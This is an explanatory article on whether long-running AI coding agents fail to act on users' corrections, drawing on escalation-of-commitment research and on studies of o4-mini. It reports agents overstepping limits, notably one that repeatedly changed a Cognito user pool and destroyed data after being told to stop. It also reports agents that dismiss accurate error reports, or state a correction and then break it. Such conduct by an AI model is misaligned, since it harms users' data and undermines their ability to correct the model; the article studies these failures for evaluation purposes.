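# Do long-horizon AI agents fail to update on corrective feedback from humans?

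## What it means to fail to update on a correction

An AI agent fails to update on a correction when a person tells it that something is wrong, it has good reason to act on the message, and it goes on much as before. Agents that run on language models can work for minutes or hours on a single request, and the person who made the request often steps in along the way to correct them. Psychologists call a similar pattern in people escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a chosen course of action after evidence that it is failing. Barry Staw first described it in 1976. Much of the evidence on agents comes from programming, where the software keeps detailed logs.

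Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 recorded coding sessions. In one of them, a developer wanted passwordless login for an application whose accounts were stored in an Amazon Cognito "user pool". The agent edited the project's Terraform files, which a program uses to build or rebuild cloud infrastructure. Those edits changed the user pool and destroyed existing users' data. The developer told the agent this, in capitals and with a lot of swearing, and said that changing the pool was the wrong answer. The agent then changed the pool's configuration again. An error showed that the new change would have deleted the pool a second time. The agent wrote that it needed "to STOP touching the User Pool configuration entirely" only after the developer pointed this out. The developer had to recover the lost state by hand, and told the agent to stop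 implementing and only plan a safe recovery.

The log contains a clear correction followed by the same error. It is harder to tell why the error came back. The agent may not have noticed that its next edit changed the pool, or it may have meant to leave the pool alone and changed it by mistake.

### Agents, context and harness

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. A coding agent's tools open files, edit them and run commands. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) logged 2 million tool calls by coding agents in real use, and more than 45% were shell commands rather than edits. A long-horizon task takes dozens to hundreds of steps, and the full record of those steps is called the trajectory. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) uses the word steerability for an agent's ability to expose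 its decision points to a person and respond to that person's control signals throughout a task. Updating on corrections is part of responding to those signals.

At each step the model reads its context: the instructions, messages, earlier actions and results. A correction given at step 10 can influence step 80 only if the model can still read the message, or something the agent wrote or changed because of it. When the context fills up, the software commonly replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction, and the summary may omit the correction.

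The harness is the software around the model that runs its tools and manages its context. It also determines when a user's message reaches the model. In *KISS Sorcar* (2026), an assistant for programming and other work, a message the user types during a run is added to the trajectory, and the agent takes it up at the next safe decision point. Harness settings can change an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same. When users complained in spring 2026 that the coding agent Claude Code had got worse, its maker Anthropic traced the trouble to three issues, including a lower default for how much the model reasons before it answers. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected. A failure to update can therefore come from the model, the harness, or the interaction between them.

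### Corrections, warnings, new wishes and error messages

A correction is a message in which a user tells the agent that something it did or plans to do is wrong. Corrections often concern finished work, which the agent can inspect. Responding to a warning about a plan is more demanding, because the agent has to give weight to a prediction before anything has failed.

A warning also differs from a suggestion. Microsoft's *Your agent already has a plan* (2026) describes agents that had to upgrade a software project and tended to edit only the file of package versions, which was not enough. A tip in the documentation named a tool that would do the whole upgrade, but only one of five runs used it. With an added warning that editing the file alone would cause build failures, all five runs used the tool. Five runs on one task is a very small sample, and the text came from a web page rather than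 a user. Still, one would expect a sensible reader to respond the same way, because the tip offered an alternative but gave no reason to think the current plan would fail.

Sometimes the user wants something else. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a developer who first asked the agent to hide a command and later decided to remove it entirely. The agent had made no mistake, but it should still change course because the user has authority over what to build. A user's claim that a plan will crash is instead evidence, which may be good or bad. Many real messages contain both a change in what the user wants and evidence about whether a plan will work.

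Environment feedback consists of tool results, error messages and test outcomes that no person wrote in response to the agent. An agent is over-persistent if it continues after the evidence it has seen shows that continuing cannot succeed, whether or not a person has given it feedback.

Studies define pushback and correction differently. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded sessions, counts a message as pushback if the person says the agent got something wrong, refuses or reverts its work, interrupts it, or changes the approach because of what it did. It excludes messages that supply information the agent could not have had, whereas Baumann and colleagues count messages that supply missing information as "correction". A count of pushback is therefore not a count of agents' errors, and it is even further from a count of the corrections they ignored.

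### Six steps from a correction to its effect

For a correction to work, the agent has to read it, understand it, accept it, turn it into a new plan, act on that plan, and keep following the correction for the rest of the task. A language model may not go through these as separate steps, but a failure at each can leave a different trace in the trajectory.

An agent fails to read a correction when the message never enters its context, or drops out before the agent needs it. Users also correct agents by changing the code themselves instead of sending a message. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), a benchmark for this situation, some agents missed the user's change.

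An agent can misunderstand only part of a request. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that understand the main request but miss an "except" or an "only if", with results that look fine until much later. An agent can also do the opposite of what the user wants. In an example collected by Tang and colleagues, a developer asked why slide 2 of a presentation was showing landscape. The developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape, but the agent took the question as a complaint and forced the slides into another format.

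An agent that understands a message may still not accept it. Another developer pasted in build errors that named specific source files. The agent replied that those files did not exist in the project and blamed a stale configuration, but the next build produced the same errors. This looks like feedback resistance, which means repeating an error after receiving clear and accurate feedback about it. The term describes only the outcome, which can result from a failure at any of the steps.

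An agent can accept a correction without making a better plan. In one session, which Baumann and colleagues' automated rating scored at 10 out of 100, the agent kept making new edits to the wrong animation parameter despite the user's corrections, and never checked the assumption behind those edits.

An agent sometimes plans correctly but then does work that doesn't follow the plan. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this the access–compliance gap in *TellOnce*. They built coding tasks from real cases in which an agent had violated a user's correction, and put the relevant rules directly in the context. Six models satisfied 54.0% of the checks on average. In some failures, the agent acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in its plan, then delivered files that broke the rule.

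Agents have the most trouble continuing to follow a correction over a long task. Tang and colleagues attributed 4.30% of the breakdowns they catalogued to context loss, such as when an agent returned to an earlier interface style or deleted something the developer had asked it to preserve. An old error can also survive in the notes that some agents save between conversations. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied agents that save users' wrong claims in their notes. When the user took a claim back in conversation, the failure rate on later tasks in the same domain fell only from 36.3% to 33.6% in one harness and from 37.9% to 35.1% in another. Corrections aimed at the notes themselves worked better.

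### Why the final result does not locate the failure

Suppose an agent completes each of the six steps nine times in ten. It then completes all six for 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of corrections. Another agent might handle five steps perfectly but lose 47% of corrections when the harness compacts its context. Both agents would have the same score but need quite different repairs.

Inability to do the task also lowers an agent's score. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 12 bugs that no agent had solved, though each needed only a simple fix. The best agents found the right file in all 12 cases, but 10 of the failures were due to poor architectural judgment, typically a repair to the symptom instead of the cause. No user had corrected these agents, so they had no feedback to ignore. If someone had told them that the first patch was wrong, they might have accepted the correction at once and still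 produced another wrong patch.

An agent can also make a correct fix and later undo it. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) describes a run in which the patch at turn 34 was identical to the reference solution. Fourteen steps later, the agent attempted the same fix again and deleted a line that the program needed. If a user's correction had led to the correct patch, testing only the final code would have made that correction look useless.

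Reading the whole trajectory helps to identify the cause, but Tang and colleagues still could not determine it in 26.85% of their episodes. Broad labels also make causes harder to distinguish. *Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaviour in coding agents, separates infinite loops from failures to follow instructions, but the second category includes both agents that ignore the original constraints and agents that fail to take in later feedback.

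A better method is to change one thing in a run and observe the result. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) replays a failed run up to the moment before the agent submits its work, sends a user message that corrects one false claim, and asks for a revised patch. Two of the researchers then judge whether the revision repairs the defect they had linked to that claim. This isolates the effect of a correction far better than a success rate does, but the message arrives at the very end and explicitly requests a revision, so the test cannot show whether the agent would have remembered the correction a hundred steps later.

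### When an agent should change its plan

Not every correction deserves to succeed. How far a warning should move an agent depends on how much more often the user warns about bad plans than about good ones, and Bayes' rule turns that into a number:

P(works | warning) = P(works) × P(warning | works) ÷ [P(works) × P(warning | works) + P(fails) × P(warning | fails)]

Suppose an agent gives its plan a 0.80 chance of working, and the user warns against 90% of plans that would fail and 10% of plans that would work. Out of 100 such plans, 80 would work and 20 would fail, so the user warns against 8 good plans and 18 bad ones. Since only 8 of those 26 plans would work, the agent should lower its estimate to 0.31 after a warning. A less discerning user might warn against 60% of failing plans and 40% of working ones, giving 12 correct warnings and 32 false alarms. After a warning from this user, the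 agent should lower its estimate only to 0.73.

A lower chance of success justifies stopping only if an alternative is better. Suppose success is worth 100 points and finishing the current plan takes another 20 points of effort. A different approach, which the warning doesn't apply to, has a 0.60 chance of success and takes 40 points of effort. The agent should pick the option with the higher expected value, which is the chance of success times 100, minus the remaining effort.

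| Situation | Chance the plan works | Value of finishing it | Value of switching | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.80 | 60 | 20 | Stay |
| Warning, 90%/10% user | 0.31 | 11 | 20 | Switch |
| Warning, 60%/40% user | 0.73 | 53 | 20 | Stay |

The two options are equally good when the plan has a 0.40 chance of working. If that chance starts at 0.80, a single warning lowers it below 0.40 only if the warning is more than six times as likely when the plan will fail as when it will work.

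The rule does not include past costs. If the agent has already spent 50, it cannot recover that 50 under either option, so the ranking stays the same. Past work still matters when it reduces the remaining cost, and finishing may cost only 20 because the solution is already half built. An agent that stays with a half-finished plan is therefore not necessarily escalating. An experiment has to hold the remaining costs fixed to show that the money or effort already spent affected the agent's decision.

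The agent often has a third option, which is to test whether the plan works before it spends the 20. A test that settled the question would be worth up to about 18 after the first user's warning and up to about 11 after the second's. The agent can also make a handoff, which means stopping to ask the person for help.

Outside an experiment, the agent isn't told a user's error rates and has to estimate them from the message and the situation. This was easy in the Cognito case because the developer reported that data had already disappeared, which people very rarely say about a harmless change. Many other warnings are vaguer, and whether the agent should have updated on them depends on what it could have known at the time, not on how things turned out.

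The opposite error is caving, which means giving up a correct answer or plan because a user objects. Experimenters have measured it in language models as well. With the numbers above, an agent that caves to the unreliable user loses about 33 in expected value, compared with about 9 for one that ignores the reliable user. Coding agents in *SWE-Touch* sometimes made a similar error by deferring to code from the user that conflicted with the task, and 63.3% of the failed runs still contained the conflicting code at the end. An agent that agrees with everybody would get a perfect score on a test in which the user is always right, so a fair test has to include corrections that the agent should reject.

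## Why people stay with failing plans

In 1976 Barry Staw reported that people who had chosen a plan themselves sometimes spend more on it after bad results, which are usually a reason to spend less. Well over a hundred studies of this effect, called escalation of commitment, have followed. Researchers still disagree about its causes, and some recent attempts to repeat Staw's result have failed. Anyone who uses a version of his experiment to test AI agents for escalation faces the same problems. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) adapted the experiment for one of OpenAI's models.

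### Staw's experiment

In Staw's study, 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois each played a financial officer at a company with falling earnings. The company had decided to put an extra $10 million into either its consumer products division or its industrial products division. Some students chose the division and wrote a brief justification, while others read that another financial officer had already chosen.

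The students then saw financial figures for the five years after that decision. In one version, the chosen division had returned to profit while the other kept declining. In the second version, the chosen division had sunk further and the rejected one had recovered. Staw assigned the versions at random, so the students who got bad news had not made worse choices than the rest. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the two divisions however they liked, and Staw recorded how much went to the division that had received the first $10 million.

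*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) ran the same procedure with 400 people recruited online. The table gives the average second allocation to the originally chosen division, in millions of dollars.

| Who made the first choice | Results | Staw | Dhanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Bad | 13.07 | 8.41 |
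| The participant | Good | 9.18 | 11.49 |
| Someone else | Bad | 9.43 | 6.99 |
| Someone else | Good | 8.35 | 9.02 |

In Staw's experiment, students who inherited the first choice of division gave it $1.08 million more after bad results than after good ones. That may have been reasonable, since a division in trouble may need the money more. Among students who saw good results, those who had made the choice themselves gave $0.83 million more than those who had inherited it, perhaps because they liked that division better. Students who had chosen a failing division gave it $13.07 million, compared with the roughly $10.26 million they would have given if these two effects added up.

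The extra $2.81 million is the interaction between responsibility and bad results, and it is the evidence of escalation. A failing division needs the same amount of money no matter who chose it, so need can't explain why bad results had a much larger effect on the students who had chosen the division themselves. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, since investing more lets people keep treating their first decision as sound.

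The replication by Dhanda and colleagues did not find this pattern. People again gave more to a division they had chosen themselves, but the difference was smaller after bad results ($1.42 million) than after good ones ($2.47 million). This interaction was in the opposite direction from the one expected, though it was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants also gave less to failing divisions than to successful ones, whereas Staw's participants had given more to failing ones. Even those who had chosen a failing division gave most of the new money to the other division.

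In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021), 365 Polish-speaking participants put more money into successful projects than failing ones, and whether they had made the first choice themselves made no detectable difference. The sample was large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a responsibility effect about half the size of Staw's. The researchers left out the written justification, partly because explaining a choice also helps people remember the information behind it. If writing down reasons helps commit people to a choice, that omission weakened the test. They also describe the preference for successful projects as consistent with Staw's findings, but his participants put more money into failing projects on average.

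Null results go back decades. In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, Singer and Singer (1986) tested only participants who had chosen a division that then did badly, and observed no escalation. Participants who thought that outside forces largely control what happens to them cut the division's funding, while those who thought they were in control themselves split the money about evenly. Because no group had inherited the choice, the study could not measure the interaction between responsibility and bad results. In *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, responsibility and bad results each contributed to escalation, but neither was necessary for it. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists the Polish study as a failure and a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as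 mixed.

People seem to favour plans they have chosen, at least in some settings. The evidence that failure strengthens this preference is much weaker.

### Money already spent

In Staw's experiment, the company had always spent the same $10 million before the second decision. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, varied the earlier spending. A sunk cost is money, time or effort that a person cannot get back. The sunk cost effect is a greater tendency to continue something because of such a cost.

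Their most realistic test took place at a university theatre. The researchers randomly assigned the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets to pay the normal price of $15 or get a discount of $2 or $7. After removing six people who had bought as couples, they counted how many tickets each person used. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ reliably.

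Since everyone already had the tickets, the price should not have affected whether an evening at the theatre was worthwhile. But the evidence that price had an effect is fairly thin. The difference for the first five plays was statistically significant only in one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in a single predicted direction, and the analysis of the whole season found no reliable effect. A $7 discount also had no more effect than a $2 discount, which is odd if people respond to how much they have paid.

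The effect looked much larger in a story about an airline company. Participants imagined they were its president and had spent $10 million on a plane that radar could not detect. With the project 90% complete, a competitor began selling a faster and more economical plane of the same kind. Of 48 participants, 41 chose to spend the remaining funds to finish the project. In another version, work had not started, and an employee proposed spending the company's last $1 million of research money on such a plane. Only 10 of 60 participants agreed.

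Part of this gap may have arisen because a final $1 million might complete a $10 million plane, while $1 million spent from scratch might produce an inferior one. Arkes and Blumer therefore raised the price of the new project to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 participants agreed to it. This made the planes comparable, but the new one would now cost ten times as much as finishing the old one. Neither comparison held both the quality of the plane and the remaining cost fixed, so some participants could have continued because of future costs and benefits rather than the money already spent.

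People who had already spent the money also put the plane's chance of financial success at 41%, compared with 34% among those who had not started. The researchers could not tell whether this optimism led people to continue or whether people became optimistic to fit their decision. Either way, someone in this position might explain the choice by the plane's prospects and never mention the money already spent.

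Another of their stories shows how easily other motives can be mistaken for a sunk cost effect. Participants imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of 61 people, 33 chose the expensive trip. When a different group imagined winning a free choice between the two trips, 44 of 86 still chose the expensive one, which can't have been due to a sunk cost because they had paid for neither. Many participants may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip, despite what they were told. Economics training made little difference. Among students in an economics class that had taught sunk costs, 33% chose the expensive trip, compared with 36% of psychology students who had never taken economics.

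A later experiment avoids most of these difficulties. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had participants work to earn a lottery and then offered to exchange it for a clearly better one. 23% kept the lottery they had earned. The researchers attributed roughly a third of this to the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because you own it. Taken at face value, that leaves about 15% of participants who kept a worse lottery because of the work they had put in, which is a real effect but far smaller than the one in the airline story.

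Results also depend on the kind of task. Białek and colleagues cite Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), who found a sunk cost effect when people answered hypothetical questions and a reverse effect when the same people made decisions in a behavioural experiment. Similarly, an AI agent's answer about a hypothetical business scenario may not predict what it does with a half-finished program.

### Rival explanations

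Arkes and Blumer thought that people continue mainly because they don't want to appear wasteful. This is close to self-justification, since stopping would mean admitting that the earlier money was wasted. In one of their stories, a person has cooked two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $3 and one for $5, and can eat only one. Most participants had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and 2 the $3 one.

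The desire not to waste a past investment can also make people reject a better tool. In another story, participants owned a printing company and could buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for $10,000. When the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 77% bought the press. When it had just spent that money on a new press of its own, only 53% did, even though the competitor's press offered the same percentage improvement over what the company had.

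Prospect theory offers an explanation that doesn't depend on pride or embarrassment. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed it in 1979 to describe how people value gains and losses. It holds that people measure outcomes from a reference point, and that each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Someone already well below the reference point would feel little extra pain from another small loss, but a large benefit from getting back to even.

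Arkes and Blumer explain the mechanism with an example from the economist Richard Thaler, in which a snowstorm begins before a football game. Suppose that losing x dollars has a value of −√x, sitting in the storm is as unpleasant as losing $16, and the game has a value of +4. A person with a free ticket gets 4 − √16 = 0 from going and 0 from staying home, so they are indifferent. If the ticket cost $9, staying home has a value of −√9 = −3. Going combines the two losses into one of $25, for a total of 4 − √25 = −1. The person who paid will therefore go out in the storm, although the $9 is gone whether they go or stay.

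The result holds only if the person still counts the ticket as a loss. Someone who had written off the $9 would start again from zero and be as indifferent as the person with the free ticket.

Sunk costs usually grow as a project nears completion, so people may continue because they are close to finishing rather than because of what they have spent. Finishing may become a goal in itself, and continuing may also be sensible because less work remains. In 1993, Donald Conlon and Howard Garland separated the two effects by varying the share of the budget spent independently of the share of the project completed. People's willingness to continue depended strongly on how much was completed and little on how much was spent.

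People in large organisations face pressures to continue that students in laboratory experiments do not. *Vicarious Entrapment* describes how the Long Island Lighting Company set out in 1965 to build a nuclear power plant for an estimated $70 million. The company continued through cost overruns and regulatory setbacks, and spent more than $6 billion on a plant that never operated commercially. By the middle of such a project, jobs, departments and political alliances depend on it, so even people who privately expect it to fail may have good personal reasons to support it.

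Finally, people who choose a plan may have believed in it more from the beginning. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey argue in *Preference-based escalation* that this explains the responsibility effect. People who make the first choice normally prefer the option they chose, while a group that inherits the choice includes some people who would have picked the alternative.

Suppose that after bad results, people give $11 million to a division they already preferred and $7 million to one they didn't. People who had chosen the division themselves would give it an average of $11 million. If half of those who inherited the choice had preferred the other division, their average would be $9 million. The $2 million difference would look like self-justification even though nobody was defending a past decision. The same sorting would produce a similar difference after good results, which fits what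 Dhanda and colleagues found better than it fits Staw's averages.

These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when a new person takes over, or when more money has been spent on a project but its future costs and prospects are unchanged.

| Explanation | A new person takes over | The sunk cost is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Less persistence, because the newcomer has no mistake to defend | More persistence by the person who made the choice |
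| Prospect theory | Less persistence if the newcomer writes off the loss, otherwise no change | More persistence |
| Closeness to completion | No change | No change if the same share of the work is done |
| Organisational pressure | Little change if the newcomer faces the same pressures | More persistence only if the spending has created more supporters |
| Prior preference | Less persistence on average, because some newcomers never liked the plan | No change |

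The evidence on newcomers is mixed. When Arkes and Blumer changed the airline story so that participants judged another company's project, 64% still wanted to finish the plane, compared with 85% when participants imagined being the president. Only 5% wanted to start it from scratch. Participants had no decision of their own to justify, so self-justification can explain at most the 21-point drop. In a 2018 study by Olivola, people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake if somebody else had put time, effort and money into it.

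Dhanda and colleagues also tested the effect of responsibility, using a story about a $10 bet that a bus would arrive soon. Some of their 568 participants imagined making the bet, and others imagined taking it over from a friend. The researchers could not reproduce an earlier finding that people who had made the bet were more willing to continue it. By contrast, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon found conditional support in a working organisation for the idea that giving later decisions to someone else reduces escalation.

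Dustin Sleesman and colleagues brought much of this literature together in a 2012 meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically. They found more escalation when people had spent more money or time, were personally responsible for the first decision, faced a threat to their ego, or were close to completing the project. People escalated less when the information was framed positively, as prospect theory predicts. There was little research on organisational causes. The meta-analysis supports several explanations, which can all apply to the same project. But the studies it combined were run before preregistration became common, and small studies with striking results are easier to publish. The weaker results of the later replications suggest that responsibility has a smaller effect than the older literature implies.

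An AI agent could show some of these patterns without caring about its reputation. A half-finished plan in its context may make it more likely to take the plan's next step, and an agent that chose a plan may have weighed the evidence differently from one that was given the plan. If the results improve after a new agent takes over, that alone would not show that the first agent had been defending its earlier choice.

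### When persistence is reasonable

Michael Bowen objected in 1987 that researchers in many experiments had labelled people irrational for making reasonable decisions with poor information. In Staw's case the students saw five years of results, but nobody told them what return another dollar would bring in either division. A failing division might be beyond rescue, or it might have received too little money the first time. Since the students couldn't tell which from the case, none of the four averages is a mistake in itself. Bowen called such situations decision dilemmas.

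Northcraft and Wolf pointed out in 1984 that a person who has waited a long time for a bus may be right to keep waiting, because the bus is more likely to arrive soon. Arkes and Blumer accept this point for some cases. The time spent waiting is a sunk cost, but it is also evidence about when the bus will come. An observer who sees only that the person refuses to take a taxi can't tell whether they are staying because of the time they have already spent or because they expect the bus soon.

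Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) tested Bowen's idea directly. Participants repeatedly decided how much to spend on marketing a software product. In the first phase, some received clear feedback about how the product was doing and others received ambiguous feedback. Everyone then received negative feedback. Participants whose earlier feedback had been ambiguous increased their spending, while those who had received clear feedback did not.

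This supports Bowen's claim that ambiguity contributes to escalation, but it doesn't show that everyone who escalated was being reasonable. After a confusing history, a person learns less from a single bad result, so it makes sense to react slowly. Spending more is harder to justify, though a participant might have done so to find out whether a larger budget would work. An experimenter would need to know what the participant expected to learn before calling the decision an error.

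Defenders of escalation research have a good reply to the general objection. Staw did not need to know the correct allocation, because he compared groups that saw the same figures. Those figures were equally ambiguous for the students who had made the first choice and for those who had inherited it, so ambiguity alone can't explain why the two groups responded differently.

The reply works only if the groups differed in nothing else that matters, but according to the argument from prior preferences, they did. Staw could randomly assign who got to choose, but not which division a chooser liked. An experimenter could close this gap by asking everybody which division they prefer before assigning responsibility, and then comparing only people whose preferred division received the first $10 million. If choosers still gave more to a failing division than people who had merely agreed with the choice,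 prior preference could no longer explain the difference.

Researchers can also avoid Bowen's objection by studying decisions in which one option is clearly better. The lottery experiment did this, and most participants switched. For AI agents, researchers can build tasks in which the current plan cannot work, or in which starting over saves a known amount of work. The right choice is then clear, but researchers learn little about the more ambiguous cases in which people seem most likely to escalate.

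### Warnings from other people

The students in Staw's experiment got their bad news from a table of figures. In a real project, it often comes from a colleague or an auditor, and the person in charge has to decide whether to believe them. Researchers who study software projects call it the "deaf effect" when a decision-maker receives a report that a project is in trouble and continues anyway. This is the closest parallel in escalation research to a user telling an AI agent that its plan will fail.

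Michael Cuellar, Mark Keil and Roy Johnson examined the deaf effect in a 2006 laboratory experiment. Participants read about a troubled software project, received a report of serious problems, and decided whether to continue. When the person who made the report was credible, participants considered the report more relevant and were less willing to continue.

Whether people heed a warning also depends on how they see the person giving it. In 2016 Arno Nuijten, Mark Keil and Harry Commandeur studied internal auditors' warnings about project risks. Decision-makers were more likely to heed a warning when they saw the auditor as a partner than as an opponent.

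People are often right to pay less attention to warnings from someone with low credibility. A manager who carries on after a warning from someone who calls every project a disaster isn't showing a worrying failure to listen. An opponent may also have a motive to exaggerate. But a hostile auditor can still be right nearly every time, and a manager who ignores that auditor because of the hostility is making a mistake.

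Objections from other people may have less influence than one would expect. In the 2012 meta-analysis, resistance from others had little relationship with escalation. The studies it covered varied in who objected and how much they knew, so the result can't show how people respond to a specific warning from a reliable source. A better test would show all participants the same record of an auditor's correct warnings and false alarms, and change only whether the auditor appears as a partner or an opponent. Any difference in whether participants heed the warning would then come from the relationship, not the quality of the evidence.

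## The human escalation experiment repeated on language models

Staw's experiment is easy to give to a language model, because the whole case is text and the answer is a sum of money, but researchers began with a simpler test. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including escalation. Each escalation test described a past business decision, gave evidence that it had been wrong, and asked how strongly the model intended to change it. Each test had two versions, one attributing the decision to the model and the other to somebody else. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, and a positive score meant that the model was more reluctant to change its own decision than somebody else's.

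GPT-4o scored 0.12, which is roughly what a model would get for a 50% intention to change another person's decision and a 44% intention to change its own. Escalation ranked 21st among the 30 biases. However, the model had never made its "own" decision, which was only a sentence in the prompt. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reused these tests on three older models but pooled the biases of judgment, so it has no separate result for escalation.

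### Staw's design with o4-mini

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Emilio Barkett, Olivia Long and Paul Kröger, August 2025) reports 6,500 trials across four studies on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

The first study repeated Staw's design in 2,000 trials. In half of them, the model read ten years of financial figures and chose which division would get the first $10 million. The researchers then told it that senior management was watching its performance and that its job depended on sound judgment. In the other half, the model played a newly hired executive whose predecessor had chosen the division. In both halves, the model then saw good or bad results and divided another $20 million.

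A failing division got $4.65 million on average if the model had chosen it and $5.18 million if the model had inherited it. A recovering division got $14.41 million if chosen and $14.19 million if inherited. The interaction between responsibility and bad results, which is the effect of having chosen a failing division minus the effect of having chosen a recovering one, was +$2.81 million in Staw's data and −$0.75 million here. In the 500 trials in which the model had chosen a division that then failed, it never gave that division more than $8 million.

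The reversal is small in dollars but statistically clear, because the model's answers varied very little. However, the 500 trials are repeated samples from one model with nearly the same prompt, rather than answers from 500 different people. The statistics therefore show that the difference would probably recur with these prompts, but not that it would recur with different wording.

The conditions differed in wording as well as responsibility, and the wording could well matter. Only the model that had made the first choice read that its job depended on sound judgment, and this alone might make it more cautious about a failing division. Prior preference can't explain the reversal, because it would have the opposite effect.

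The researchers contrast this "rational divestment" with human behaviour, but the contrast holds mainly for Staw's students. Participants in the later replications, including the one by Białek and colleagues, also favoured successful projects. o4-mini differed from them by reacting more strongly. Bad results lowered its allocation by $9 million to $10 million, compared with $2 million to $3 million for the participants of Dhanda and colleagues. The stronger reaction wasn't necessarily better judgment, because Staw's case has the ambiguity that Bowen criticised.

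### Advice to another executive

In the next 2,000 trials, the model played a consultant. A financial vice president had invested $10 million in one of two divisions without consulting it. After five years of results, the vice president proposed either to reinvest in the same division or to move the new money to the other, and asked for the model's advice.

| Results of the first investment | Vice president's proposal | Trials in which the model supported it |
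|---|---|---|
| Good | Reinvest | 5.6% |
| Good | Move to the other division | 85.8% |
| Bad | Reinvest | 0% |
| Bad | Move to the other division | 12.6% |

Escalation means reinvesting after bad results, which the model never supported in 500 trials. The researchers nevertheless report that the model "supported escalation" in 26% of cases (520 of 2,000), counting every time it agreed with the vice president. In 492 of those cases it agreed to move money away from the original division, and in the other 28 it agreed to reinvest in a division that was doing well.

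The rest of the table is strange because the results seem to contradict what o4-mini did when it controlled the money itself. It had given about 70% to a division that had recovered, but as a consultant it apparently supported abandoning such a division 85.8% of the time. It had also taken most of the money out of failing divisions, but as a consultant it rejected most proposals to leave one.

A scoring mistake could explain part of this. If the percentages record how often the model favoured the original division, regardless of what the vice president proposed, two of the results would make sense. The 85.8% would mean that the model usually argued against abandoning a recovering division, and the 12.6% that it rarely defended a failing one. But the 5.6% would remain unexplained, because the model would rarely have favoured a recovering division even when the vice president wanted to keep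 it.

Settling this would require reading the model's answers. Under either interpretation, o4-mini did not encourage an executive to put more money into a failing division. The model had no earlier decision of its own to defend, so this is evidence about whether it gives bad advice, not whether it tries to justify its own choices.

### Two models deciding together

In 500 trials, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about the second investment after the first had gone badly. In 251 trials, they were peers who had to decide jointly. In the other 249, one was a vice president who made the decision and the other only advised. The researchers report escalation in 99.2% of the trials with peers and 46.2% of those with a hierarchy.

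The paper never defines escalation for this study. The natural definition is giving more than half the money to the failing division. By that standard, the rate for a single model responsible for the first choice was zero, because it never gave such a division more than $8 million of the $20 million. If adding a second copy of the model really raised the rate from zero to 99.2%, the finding would be important for anyone who runs teams of agents.

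Readers can't check it from the published figures. The paper gives the average share that went to the consumer products division as 0.462 with a hierarchy and 0.992 between peers, which are exactly the two escalation rates. The groups are almost equal in size, so those averages would make the overall average about 0.73, but the paper gives 0.487. It looks as though someone copied the escalation rates into the wrong column. The researchers also write that about 68 cases of escalation would be expected in each group if hierarchy made no difference, but their totals imply about 182 cases with escalation and 68 without.

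The two divisions' allocations differed by $12.7 million on average, so a typical pair put about $16 million into one division and $4 million into the other. That gap would appear whether pairs gave most of the money to the failing division or to the other one. If the scoring counted any lopsided split as escalation, the escalation rate would be very high in either case.

In their discussion, the researchers first list this study among those that showed rational decisions, then a few paragraphs later describe it as near-universal escalation. Until someone reanalyses the trials, the 99.2% figure is weak evidence that groups of models escalate.

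### A character with a stake in the failing division

In the last 2,000 trials, the model played a vice president of finance who had championed one division for more than twenty years. That division was declining while a competing one was gaining. The character's stock options depended on the declining division, and the character was also going through a divorce, paying a child's college tuition and worried about being fired. The model had to divide $50 million and consider the choice as a leader facing sunk costs and concerned about reputation.

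On average, the model gave 68.95% of the money, or about $34.5 million, to the failing division. The researchers classed anything below 40% as "low escalation", so even a model that withdrew nearly all the money would have counted as escalating. They classed 60% or more as high or very high escalation, and 97.45% of the trials fell in that range.

Their test compares the average with an even split, but nothing in the case makes 50% the right answer. A fair comparison would need a group of trials in which the character had no history with the division, and the study had none. The stock options are a particular problem because an executive whose wealth depends on a division has a selfish reason to fund it, whether or not they supported it in the past. The model was also told about the first decision instead of making it. The prompt included emotions and debts that would lead most readers to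 expect the character to keep supporting the division, so the model may simply have written a plausible ending to the story.

The 2,000 trials also provide less evidence than 2,000 varied decisions would, because the model seems to have repeated a couple of stock answers. The 25th percentile and the median were both 64.61%, and the 75th percentile and the maximum were both 83.60%, so at least half of the trials must have ended in one of these two exact figures.

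A better version of the experiment would keep the stock options, the divorce and the tuition, but say that a predecessor had championed the failing division. If the model still gave that division 69% of the money, the earlier commitment would not be the cause. The researchers could also tie the stock options to the healthy division and see whether the model shifted money there.

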